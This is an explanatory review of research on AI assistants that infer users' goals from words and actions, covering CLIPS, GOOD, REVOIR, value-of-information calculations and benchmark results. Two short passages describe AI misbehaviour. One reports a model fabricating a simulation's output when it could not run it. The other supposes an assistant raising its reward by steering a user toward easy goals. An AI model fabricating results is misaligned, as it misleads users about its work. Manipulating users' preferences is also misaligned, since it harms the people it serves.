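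Over three turns, waiting is 729 times as likely under the green plan as under the others (0.9³/0.1³). If the assistant counted the waiting as evidence, its belief in the green gem would rise from 0.1% to 51%. It would conclude that she probably doesn't need help, although she has just asked for it. It would become more confident in this conclusion the longer it then stood still.

The waiting came from the assistant's own policy, and it is a mistake to treat it as if it came from her plan. The policy depends only on what the assistant has already seen and heard, so the waiting can't reveal anything new about her goal. CLIPS therefore multiplies its belief by the probability of the human's words and actions at each step, and leaves out the probability of its own actions. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, it conditions on do(aᴿ), which means it treats these actions as its own choices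 rather than as observations.

The assistant's actions still matter indirectly, because they change the situation in which the human makes her next choice. An outside observer watching two people carry out a shared plan can learn from both people's actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier models of cooperation applied the observer's formula to the participants themselves.

### Tests against other methods and human judgement

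The researchers wrote 30 problems in Doors, Keys & Gems and 25 in VirtualHome, a household simulator with 6 to 12 possible goals per scenario. A program played the human in both. In one VirtualHome problem, the human puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to work out that she wants three of each.

They compared CLIPS with versions that used only her words or only her actions. They also tested a literal assistant, which used a language model to turn the sentence into a command and then carried out the command without considering her goal. In Doors, Keys & Gems, they also tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. A hundred people each judged 15 of these problems by watching the human's moves, reading her instruction, and selecting the gems she might want and the keys or doors the assistant should deal with.

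| Method (Doors, Keys & Gems) | Probability given to the true goal | Share of the right keys and doors selected | Plan length (CLIPS = 1) | Correlation with people's goal judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Literal assistant, taking the quickest option | – | 54% | 1.55 | – |
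| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 37% | – | 0.10 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 85% | – | – |

No method could always give the true goal a probability of 1, because some problems don't contain enough information to identify it. CLIPS misjudged the goal in one problem, where the human's steps were inefficient for the gem she wanted. In VirtualHome, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. The other methods' plans there were 30% to 48% longer than those of CLIPS.

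In these tests, the assistants stopped updating their beliefs once the human had given her instructions. When the researchers let the actions-only assistant keep watching her, it selected 90% of the right keys and doors instead of 40%, and its plans were only 15% longer than those of CLIPS, or 3% longer in VirtualHome. Much of the benefit of words therefore came from the assistant knowing what to do sooner.

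The agreement with human raters is stronger evidence for the human model than the accuracy scores are, because the researchers wrote both the problems and the model. But the raters judged scenes on a screen and never worked with the assistant.

### What the GPT-4V comparison still shows

GPT-4V is long out of date, and its low score is weak evidence of what language models can do now. Its written answers show that it understood what keys were for but often misread the picture, making up labels for keys and failing to notice which gems were behind which doors. The comparison still shows that an assistant for this task needs an accurate map and a way to work out what each goal would require, as well as the ability to understand a sentence.

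*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) avoided the problem with pictures by giving language models 16 of the same maps as text. In 20 scenarios, GPT-4o identified the human's goal 85% of the time when its prompt included seven worked examples and some extra rules, and 50% of the time when it had two walkthroughs instead. The 52 people in the study scored 80% with roughly the same information as the two-walkthrough prompt. GPT-4o could do the task, but it needed more guidance than people did.

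*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) again used pictures. On 30 two-player mazes, the goal judgements of OpenAI's o3 correlated with people's at 0.81, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for the researchers' own inverse planning system. In single-player mazes where one key could open several doors, o3's correlation fell to 0.52, while the planner's was 0.75. However, o3 did slightly better than the planner when keys opened doors of a different colour, so unusual rules didn't always favour explicit planning.

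Household requests have proved harder. In a benchmark called HandMeThat, a model reads what a person has been doing, followed by a vague request, and has to find the object she wants. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5 to infer her intention before choosing its actions. It succeeded in 81% of attempts when the request was literal, but in only 18% when it had to combine the request with her earlier actions to infer her goal, and in 8% when it also had to consider why she had phrased the request that way. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so current ones may do better.

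### Talking to a partner in a maze

In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) tested a different system with 150 participants, who played with the system or with each other. The game was a simplified version of Gnomes at Night, a board game in which two players take turns moving a shared token through a maze. Each player sees a different set of walls, which limit where she can move the token, and only one player can see the treasure. The players therefore need to tell each other facts about the maze as well as what they want.

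Each participant played five rounds with another person, with an agent that could exchange messages, or with a mute agent that used the same planner. The communicating agent used GPT-3.5 to classify each message under one of nine labels: four directions, staying put, acceptance, refusal, a question, or nothing. The planner then searched for a good move and, if several were equally good, chose the one the partner had asked for. If the partner refused a move the agent had suggested, later plans did not rely on that move.

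Teams with the communicating agent needed fewer turns than teams with the mute agent in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant. The exception was the fifth round, where a long wall cut off the treasure. The researchers think the players needed to agree on a longer route in that round, but the agent could discuss only one step at a time. Pairs of people did better than either kind of mixed team, and far better in the fifth round.

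The agent also talked much more than people do. It sent about 18 messages per round to its partner's 9, whereas two people playing together sent about 7 each. Its understanding was imperfect too. In a separate test on conversations between people, GPT-3.5 chose the right label 74% of the time, compared with 53% when it predicted the next move directly. The agent's memory also included some walls that didn't exist, possibly because it had misread a message or its partner had made a mistake.

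Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, responded by using actions and messages for different purposes. Their agent learned about its partner's walls only from her moves. If she moves through a gap, the gap must be there, whereas a statement about it could be wrong. A move she doesn't make is weaker evidence, because she may not have tried it. The agent used messages only to learn where she wanted the token to go next, and these messages were squares marked on the map, not sentences. In a user study where both players could see the treasure, teams with this agent had a success rate 5.6% higher than teams with an agent limited to single-step requests.

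### What CLIPS needs in advance

CLIPS needs someone to list the possible goals in advance, and it can't handle a goal that isn't listed. It checks every listed goal and every command that each plan could produce, which is feasible for four gems or twelve ways to set a table. A programmer also has to write the planning model, including the objects, the effects of each action, the possible costs and the kinds of action worth mentioning.

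Ying and colleagues had a language model write the planning model from a description of the rules. This saves the programmer some work, but the description still has to state which actions are possible and how they work. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) removes the fixed list of goals. As a person cooks, a language model keeps suggesting dishes that fit her stated preferences and her actions so far, and rates how relevant each possible next step is to each dish. In cooking tests, the robot made significantly fewer mistakes than versions that used only words or only actions. But the ratings don't estimate how likely a person with a given goal is to do or say something, so the robot lacks the explicit human model that CLIPS uses to weigh words against actions.

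CLIPS also cannot ask what the human wants. It has no messages of its own, and the QMDP rule gives no value to gaining information. In one problem, the human asks for a yellow key while any of three gems could still be the goal, and CLIPS fetches the key on the same side of the map as all three. This works well when one action suits every likely goal. When each goal calls for different help, CLIPS has to guess which help to give, even if a short question would reveal the goal.

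## Goals that are written as sentences

CLIPS works only with goals that its designers have listed, and ordinary conversation soon goes beyond any list. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a shopping assistant to buy cake ingredients. After a few turns, she wants ingredients for a vanilla cake for 12. When the assistant asks whether it should consider anything else, she tells it not to buy dairy. Later she may name brands or remember what she already has at home.

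No designer could write out all these goals beforehand. Thirty yes-or-no requirements, such as "no nuts" or "organic only", can combine in about a billion ways, and some users will have requirements that aren't among the thirty. The designer could instead let the goal be any English sentence, which would cover almost anything a person might ask for, but there are far too many sentences for the assistant to give each one a probability. Ma and colleagues want to keep explicit probabilities so that people can see which goals the assistant rates as likely. They therefore use a short list of goals that changes during the conversation.

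### From one goal to a changing set

In CIRL, the human has one goal θ, which never changes. An open-universe assistance game replaces θ with a set of goals, written here as Gₜ, which can change at every step t. The assistant doesn't know which goals are in the set or how many there are.

| | CIRL | Open-universe assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the assistant | One goal, θ | A set of goals, Gₜ |
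| Transition rule | Gives the probability of each next state of the world | Gives the probability of each next state and each next set of goals |
| Reward | Any function of the state, the actions and θ | The number of goals in Gₜ that the current state satisfies |

As in CLIPS, each goal is a set of acceptable states. For example, the goal "no dairy" is the set of all shopping carts without dairy. If Alice wants ingredients for a vanilla cake for 12 and no dairy, a cart that meets both goals gives a reward of 2. Once an item is in the cart, getting it is no longer one of her goals.

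The new transition rule affects how the assistant should interpret contradictory statements. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want a chocolate or a vanilla cake, and whatever she says matches her current goal 90% of the time. She first says "chocolate" and later "vanilla". If her goal can't change, the two statements cancel out, and the assistant again considers both cakes equally likely. If there is a 20% chance that her goal switched in between, the assistant's belief that she wants chocolate falls from 90% to 74% before she speaks again. After she says "vanilla", its belief that she wants vanilla is 76%.

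Counting satisfied goals is a crude measure of what someone wants. If Alice's goals are "vanilla", "enough for 12" and "no dairy", a vanilla cake for 12 made with butter satisfies two of the three, and so does a dairy-free chocolate cake for 12. If she is allergic to dairy, the vanilla cake is much worse. The count also depends on how she divides her request, since "a vanilla cake for 12" could be one goal or two.

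### How GOOD ranks its candidates

Ma and colleagues' method for these games is called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue). They don't claim that it finds an optimal policy. GOOD keeps a list of candidate goal sets, each a few sentences that together might describe what the human wants. One candidate is a placeholder meaning "something else". After each stretch of dialogue, a language model reads the conversation and writes new candidates of up to eight goals each. GOOD then removes candidates that seem irrelevant or unsafe, or that have lost too many comparisons.

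To rank the rest, GOOD samples 30% of the possible pairs and asks a language model which candidate in each pair better represents what the human wants. The winner gets 2 win points and the loser gets 2 loss points. If the model rates both as equally likely, each gets 1 win point, and if it rates both as equally unlikely, each gets 1 loss point. Adding 1 to a candidate's win points gives α, and adding 1 to its loss points gives β. These are the parameters of a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a rate between 0 and 1. Here the rate is how often the candidate would win a comparison. The distribution has

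mean = α / (α + β) and variance = αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1)).

GOOD acts on a candidate if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. For example, suppose that Alice has asked for a vanilla cake for 12 without dairy, and that GOOD compares all six pairs of these four candidates:

| Candidate | Win points | Loss points | Mean | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla cake for 12, no dairy | 6 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.012 | Act on it |
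| Vanilla cake for 12 | 4 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.026 | Keep it as uncertain |
| Vanilla cake for 12 with buttercream | 0 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.015 | Remove it |
| Chocolate cake for 12, no dairy | 0 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.015 | Remove it |

The first candidate wins all three of its comparisons, the second wins two, and the last two tie as equally unlikely. The limit for removal is 5 loss points, as in the later experiments. Another language model then uses the conversation and the ranked candidates to choose whether to put dairy-free ingredients in the cart, ask Alice a question, or do both.

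With these thresholds, a single loss makes it much harder for a candidate to qualify. A candidate that never loses or ties qualifies after three wins, but one that has lost once needs eight. The variance threshold has no effect at these settings, because any candidate with a mean of 0.85 already has a variance below 0.02. Sampling matters more, because with ten candidates GOOD compares only 13 or 14 of the 45 pairs, so each candidate takes part in fewer than three comparisons on average. A candidate that starts with no points and has fewer than three comparisons can't qualify in that round, however well it fits.

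A high mean shows only that the language model ranked a candidate above the others on the list. It isn't the probability that the candidate is right, since the means in the table add up to about 1.79. If Alice also can't eat nuts and no candidate mentions this, the first candidate's mean is still 0.88.

An earlier version of GOOD was closer to Bayes' rule. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays a person with each candidate goal in turn, and the probability it gives to the user's words serves as P(m | θ). The model also plays a person with no stated goal. Suppose the candidates are cocoa and noodles, and the user says "I'd like something refreshing". If the model gives this sentence a probability of 0.001 when playing someone who wants cocoa, 0.0005 for noodles and 0.004 for no stated goal, the last option gets a probability of 73%.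 The assistant then infers that its list is missing something and proposes new goals. This method needs access to the probability of each word, which ruled out closed models. Human raters found no significant improvement over an assistant that simply read the whole conversation.

Other researchers also keep a short, changing list of possible goals. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) also uses role-play to score descriptions of what a user needs. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ask a language model to rate how well each candidate goal fits the conversation, then turn the ratings into weights.

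### Tests in shopping, robotics and coding

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on ten shopping tasks and, at first, four household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator. A language model played the user, following a written profile. One profile describes Zoe, a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and likes lemon drizzle cake. The researchers prompted the simulated users not to reveal their preferences quickly, which gave the assistant a reason to ask.

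The main baseline was an assistant that read the whole conversation but kept no list of goals. The researchers also tried a simpler version of GOOD that asks a language model to pick the most likely candidate directly. These are the scores with GPT-4.1-mini as the assistant's planner, as percentages of the maximum:

| Method | Shopping, rated by a model | Shopping, rated by people | Robot, rated by a model | Robot, rated by people |
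|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no goal list | 76 | 65 | 29 | 44 |
| GOOD with pairwise ranking | 82 | 75 | 76 | 63 |
| GOOD with direct choice | 84 | 77 | 48 | 62 |

The goal list helped most with the robot, because the baseline often got stuck repeating questions or taking useless actions. Ma and colleagues report correlations between human and model ratings of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot. But both figures can be reproduced from the three pairs of averages in the table, so they are weak evidence that the model's ratings can replace people's. The human ratings are better evidence about the methods, and they favour GOOD in both settings.

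A shopping trip took about 4 minutes with the baseline, 6 with GOOD using pairwise ranking and 8 with GOOD using direct choice. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, direct choice took 43 minutes and scored the same as the baseline (78%), while pairwise ranking took 10 minutes and scored 83%.

A 2026 revision uses newer models, expands the robot tests to ten profiles and adds coding tasks. In ten of these, the user wants a Python function and may have style preferences, such as long variable names or a comment on every line. In five others, the user wants a reported bug fixed and may be impatient or answer only the first of several questions. The revision also adds a baseline that works from a summary of the conversation. This baseline was usually the cheapest method, and GOOD with direct choice was usually the most expensive. Both versions of GOOD tended to need more rounds of interaction than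 the baselines, which raised GOOD's total cost and running time.

The revised shopping tests have a separate scoring guide for each user. In Zoe's, essential ingredients count for 40% of the score, useful ones for 20%, extras for 10% and avoiding forbidden items for 30%. One forbidden item lowers the score for that last part from 10 to 3. Zoe is allergic to peanuts, but an otherwise perfect cart that contains them would still score 7.9, which rounds to 8 out of 10. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an assistant reliably respects the requirements that matter most.

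Ma and colleagues also had a language model score how interpretable each method was, meaning how easily a reader could trace its actions to its goals. They told the model to treat a missing record of goals as a failure, so the baselines, which keep no such record, automatically lost points. GOOD's record may not fully explain its actions, since its planner receives the whole conversation as well as the goals.

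Ma and colleagues also tested the ranking step of the earlier, role-playing version of GOOD on its own. They took multiple-choice questions with five answers each and had a language model rephrase every answer four times, giving 20 candidates per question. The method then had to match the original wording of the correct answer to one of its rephrasings. It succeeded 94.4% of the time with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters and 88.3% with one of 70 billion. The list always included a correct candidate, so the test doesn't measure how often GOOD proposes the right goal, which it must do before ranking can help.

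### Do language models have coherent beliefs?

GOOD relies on a language model to estimate which goals are likely. These estimates amount to a belief, in the sense used so far, only if they follow the rules of probability, change correctly with new evidence and guide the assistant's actions.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested the first two requirements. They asked three language models for the probabilities of future events and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. Anyone who took both bets at these odds would pay 1.05 for a certain return of 1. The same model gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance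 that the death toll would "reach four figures", which means the same thing.

When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in its own chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. With all the related questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. GOOD sends its comparisons to the model in parallel, which is similar to using separate chats, so it could treat "no dairy" and "dairy-free" differently. However, the study tested stated probabilities, not comparisons between goals.

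Models were also tested on how they update their beliefs. In one task, the model had to identify an invented protein from experiments, and the prompt gave the exact probabilities. After one result, the correct belief was 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% when it answered without reasoning first, but was exactly right when it reasoned. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output when it couldn't run the simulation, but came close to the correct answer once it could run code.

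A user's sentence doesn't come with exact probabilities, so this task leaves out the difficult part of inferring a goal from words. Filbry and colleagues' other task, a game of twenty questions about animals, is closer to dialogue because the list of possible answers is open-ended. In that task, they could only check whether each model's beliefs agreed with its own judgements about individual answers. With reasoning, the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

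In the animal game, as in GOOD, the right answer may be missing from the original list, in which case Bayes' rule could never raise its probability above zero. Filbry and colleagues add new animals and rescore every candidate on the whole history, which in effect gives each one the same prior. This lets a new candidate catch up, but it makes the probabilities depend on how the list is written. For example, if the list has three versions of a chocolate cake and one vanilla cake, chocolate starts at 75%.

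An explicit list may also matter less as models improve. Filbry and colleagues re-tested BED-LLM, a system that keeps the list of animals outside the model and uses the model only to estimate how likely each answer is for each animal. Three newer reasoning models did about as well when given a single prompt to do all of this themselves. GOOD's advantage over an assistant that reads the whole conversation could shrink in the same way. Filbry and colleagues still recommend an explicit record of beliefs, because it keeps them consistent between chats and lets people inspect them.

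A model may also hold a belief without using it fully. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model, Gemma 2 9B, that recommended one of three flights in each of five rounds. After each round, the model was told which flight the user preferred. The user's preferences were four hidden weights that never changed. Before fine-tuning, the model's recommendations matched those of an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as random guesses would. Training on the users' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%.

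The researchers then estimated each model's beliefs from its internal activity. The model trained on true choices held more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. Giving it the other model's beliefs improved its choices, but not to the other model's level. Asking an assistant what it believes may therefore not reveal what it will do. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the related point that an agent can sincerely act on the probabilities it states even if they are inconsistent with each other.

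Recent models also have trouble giving up an old goal. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes models that settle on one interpretation too early and keep it after the user clarifies. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested models on long conversation histories in which users' preferences had changed. GPT-6 Astra chose the current preference 28.5% of the time and the earlier one 29.5% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon did better, at 63.5% and 19.5%. Neither model improved when the input was cut from about 117,000 tokens to 5,300 that still implied the change, so the length of the history was not the main problem.

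### When preferences form during the conversation

In most assistance games, θ exists before anyone speaks. In the cake example, Alice mentions dairy only after the assistant asks whether there is anything else. If she has an allergy, she already had the goal of avoiding dairy, and the question reminded her of it. If the assistant asks about frosting and she has never thought about it, she may form a preference on the spot. The transcripts could look the same, but in the frosting case she had no preference for the assistant to discover before it asked.

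Ma and colleagues have the assistant estimate Gₜ, the goals the human has now. A goal can therefore appear during the conversation, but this doesn't settle which goals should count when they change. Suppose a robot serves Alice a chocolate cake and she then decides she would have preferred vanilla. In an open-universe assistance game, the robot earns a reward for the cake while chocolate is her goal. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the user's intent also changes from turn to turn, but only the final intent determines the reward, so the chocolate cake would earn nothing.

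The transition rule also lets the assistant's actions affect which goals the human has next. Because the reward counts satisfied goals, an assistant could get more reward by prompting Alice to adopt several easy goals, or by steering her towards what it can already provide. The experiments don't test this, since the simulated users follow fixed profiles. Zoe reveals her preferences gradually, but she never forms or changes one. GOOD has no explicit transition rule, and uses a language model to infer from the conversation which goals are still current.

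Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give a different answer. In their model, the user has a fixed target item, such as a pair of hiking boots, but is initially aware of only some of the features that make it right for her. The assistant can make her aware of others by asking questions, showing examples or giving explanations. She can state her budget if asked, but she may need examples before she knows which style she likes and an explanation before she can say how deep the tread should be.

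The researchers checked this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They could then state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. In a benchmark with simulated users, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it knew all the preferences from the start. When it instead talked with the user for up to five turns and the user then chose from its recommendations, they found the target only 27.6% of the time. In this conversational setting, none of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category. Sometimes the right item was among the recommendations, but the user had not learned enough to recognise it.

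This model gives the assistant something definite to estimate, but only by assuming that the right item exists before the conversation starts. The sweater study shows that people can state a preference after seeing examples, but not that they would have stated the same one after seeing different examples. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that asking about preferences helps create them, and cites Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. If Alice's choice of frosting similarly depends on which pictures she sees first, the assistant can predict her answer to each set of pictures but still needs another basis for deciding which set to show her.

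## Deciding whether to ask or to act

Asking a question is a move in the game. It takes some of the user's time, and it helps only if the answer leads the assistant to do something better. Suppose Alice asks the robot for "the usual pie", and the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that she means cherry and a 30% chance that she means apple. The right pie is worth 1 to her and the wrong one is worth 0. If the robot bakes a cherry pie immediately, the result is worth 0.7 to her on average. If it asks first, it always bakes the right pie, but the question takes time that she values at 0.1. The result is then worth 0.9, so the robot should ask.

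The improvement due to the answer, before subtracting the cost of asking, is the value of information (VoI):

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b), summed over the possible answers y.

Here V(b) is the expected reward of the best action under belief b, and b_y is the belief after hearing y. The pie question has a value of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, three times the penalty for asking it.

An assistant that updates its belief correctly and then picks the best action can't expect to do worse by hearing an answer, because it could always ignore the answer. The value of information is therefore never negative, though it can be too small to justify asking. This value also grows with the stakes. If the right pie were worth 10, the same question would be worth 3. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% sure" would treat the two cases alike.

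### When the user can correct a mistake

Now suppose Alice can see which fruit the robot takes out and correct its choice, but a correction reduces their shared reward by 0.2 because of the interruption and the lost time.

| What the robot does | She wants cherry (70%) | She wants apple (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts on cherry, and she can't correct it | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Asks first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
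| Starts on cherry, and she corrects it if necessary | 1 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

Acting first is now the best choice. The human has to correct the robot only 30% of the time, so the average penalty for corrections is 0.06, less than the 0.1 penalty that every question carries. The robot should still ask before doing anything she couldn't undo.

This calculation assumes that she notices every mistake. If she noticed only half of them, acting first would earn 0.82, and the robot should ask instead. Acting first is better only if she notices at least five mistakes in six. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of 180 people using a language model, suggests that this is a lot to expect. When a response contained an error, participants who had not answered any clarifying questions reported it 38% of the time. Those who had answered some reported it 30% of the time, and were more likely to agree with the paragraph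 that contained it (66% against 57%). They also made follow-up requests in fewer trials (40% against 54%), but part of this drop may come from less careful checking rather than from a benefit of asking.

### Information that changes no decision

Many methods choose questions by expected information gain instead. They measure the assistant's uncertainty by the entropy of its belief,

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ),

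and prefer the question that is expected to reduce it most. Entropy is 0 when the assistant is certain, and 1 bit when two goals are equally likely. The robot's belief about the filling has an entropy of 0.88 bits.

Suppose Alice also has a favourite among eight lattice patterns for the top of the pie. As far as the robot knows, each pattern is equally likely to be her favourite, but the robot can only make a plain lid. The table compares three questions, each of which reduces the reward by 0.1 if asked.

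| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cherry or apple?" | 0.88 bits | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| "Which lattice pattern do you like best?" | 3 bits | 0 | −0.1 |
| "Do you want something sweet?" | 0.08 bits | 0 | −0.1 |

The lattice question removes the most uncertainty, but the robot will make a plain lid whatever she answers. The last question is about the right subject but isn't informative enough. Suppose "yes" would raise the robot's belief in cherry from 70% to 85% and "no" would lower it to 55%. Cherry is the better guess either way, so the answer can't change what the robot does.

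Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the value of information equals the expected information gain if questions are free and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the true goal. An assistant that maximises information gain therefore behaves as if the user wanted it to be certain of the goal, regardless of what it does afterwards.

Information gain is still a convenient way to score questions in guessing games, where identifying the target is the whole task. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses it for Twenty Questions and divides it by the uncertainty that remains when each question is asked. Otherwise, later questions would score lower because there was less left to find out.

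### How people decide

When deciding whether to ask a question, people seem to weigh both how uncertain they are and how bad a wrong reply would be. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 125 participants how a bartender should reply to "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list all the drinks, only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer was in the mood for. The researchers' model uses expected regret, which is how much worse the best immediate reply is, on average, than the reply the bartender would give with full knowledge. Expected regret equals the value of a question that would remove all uncertainty.

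As an illustration, let the right partial list be worth 1, the wrong one 0, and the full list 0.8 if the menu is short or 0.4 if it is long. The expected regret is then:

| The bartender's belief | Short menu | Long menu |
|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks and cocktails are equally likely | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 90% sure of one kind | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A question is most useful when the bartender is unsure and the menu is long, and the participants' choices fitted this pattern. Uncertainty about the customer's taste made them more likely to choose the question if the menu was long, and to list everything if it was short.

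In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they would be to act or ask after requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" When a request had two possible meanings instead of one, their ratings for asking rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. A third possible meaning made no further difference, although it should have made a wrong guess more likely. More serious consequences raised the ratings for asking by only 4 or 5 points. The participants imagined these situations, so their ratings may not match what they would do.

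### How REVOIR chooses

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the value of information to language-model assistants with a method called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). It operates in their conversational assistance game, where the reward is reduced by the burden the conversation places on the user. In one version of the game, the assistant's first answer or action ends the conversation. In the other, the user can accept it or send a correction.

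An exact solution would have to consider every possible conversation. REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead, and uses a language model for each of these steps:

1. It writes a few candidate intents, such as "she wants a cherry pie", and gives them weights wₙ that sum to one, based on how well they fit the conversation.
2. It drafts an answer, rates the draft against each intent, and takes the weighted average. Subtracting the cost of reading the draft gives R(b), the expected reward of acting now.
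3. If the user can correct it, it imagines the correction that a user with each intent would send, updates the weights, and estimates the reward of a second attempt.
4. It writes several possible questions, imagines how a user with each intent would answer, and estimates how well it could act after each answer.

The value of acting is

V_act(b) = R(b) + p × Σ wₙ [R(bₙ) − cost of correction n],

where p is the probability of a correction and bₙ is the belief after correction n. If the first answer is final, p is 0. The value of asking a question is

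V_ask(b) = Σ wₙ [V_act(b′ₙ) − cost of answer n] − cost of the question,

where b′ₙ is the belief after answer n. REVOIR asks its best question if V_ask is higher than V_act, and otherwise acts. In the pie example with corrections, V_act is 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94 and V_ask is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it would start on the cherry pie.

To save computation, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set p to one minus the largest weight, whatever the draft contains. This works for the pie, but p can be too high when one answer covers several intents. Suppose five intents have equal weights and the draft scores 0.9 on all of them. Few users would need to correct it, but the formula sets the probability of a correction at 80%. Ignoring costs, the estimated value of acting is then 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.62, although the highest possible reward is 1. This error biases REVOIR towards acting when users can correct it.

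### Results on ambiguous questions

CondAmbigQA is a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A language model played the user, who had one meaning in mind, and another language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

The table gives results with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model writes a short line of reasoning before each action. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that maximises information gain minus costs. The REIGN and REVOIR results are for the setting where messages were free up to 200 words for the user to read and 100 for her to write.

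| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| REIGN | 5.3 | 0.54 | 6.9 | 0.58 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.54 | 3.1 | 0.56 |

The methods that interact with the user have similar scores, and even a model that was given the right answer to rephrase scored only 0.62. REVOIR's advantage is that it interrupts the user less when she can correct it. It then asks 1.7 questions instead of 4.0 and receives 1.3 corrections, so the total number of interruptions falls from 4.0 to 3.0. The total rises for every other interactive method. With the tightest word limits, it also rose slightly for REVOIR, from 1.9 to 2.2.

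REVOIR did better against ReAct with larger models. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it scored higher than every ReAct variant when the first answer was final. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and the rule of asking until uncertainty is low came close to REVOIR's scores but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering immediately often worked better than any method that asked questions. For example, when asked about a film with several versions, the model named the actors from several of them. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, so including the extra names didn't lower the score. How useful a question looks therefore depends on whether the test counts the effort of reading a long answer.

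Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared the simulated user and the scoring model with human judgement. People agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations. When people preferred one of two answers, the scoring model's ranking matched theirs in 41 of 57 cases. These results support the general approach, but not conclusions based on score differences of 0.01 or 0.02.

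### Results on household tasks

In the ADAPT benchmark, an assistant prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of these preferences that the final state satisfies. All the methods below used Llama 3.1 70B. Ranges in the table cover both new users and users whose profiles were available for training or as examples.

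| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28–29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36–37% | 2 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 43–44% | 10 |
| Always ask | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | 50–52% | 2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 56–59% | 2 |
| Assistant told the preferences | 66% | 0 |

With example profiles in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, while the fine-tuned policy satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that asked 22 questions.

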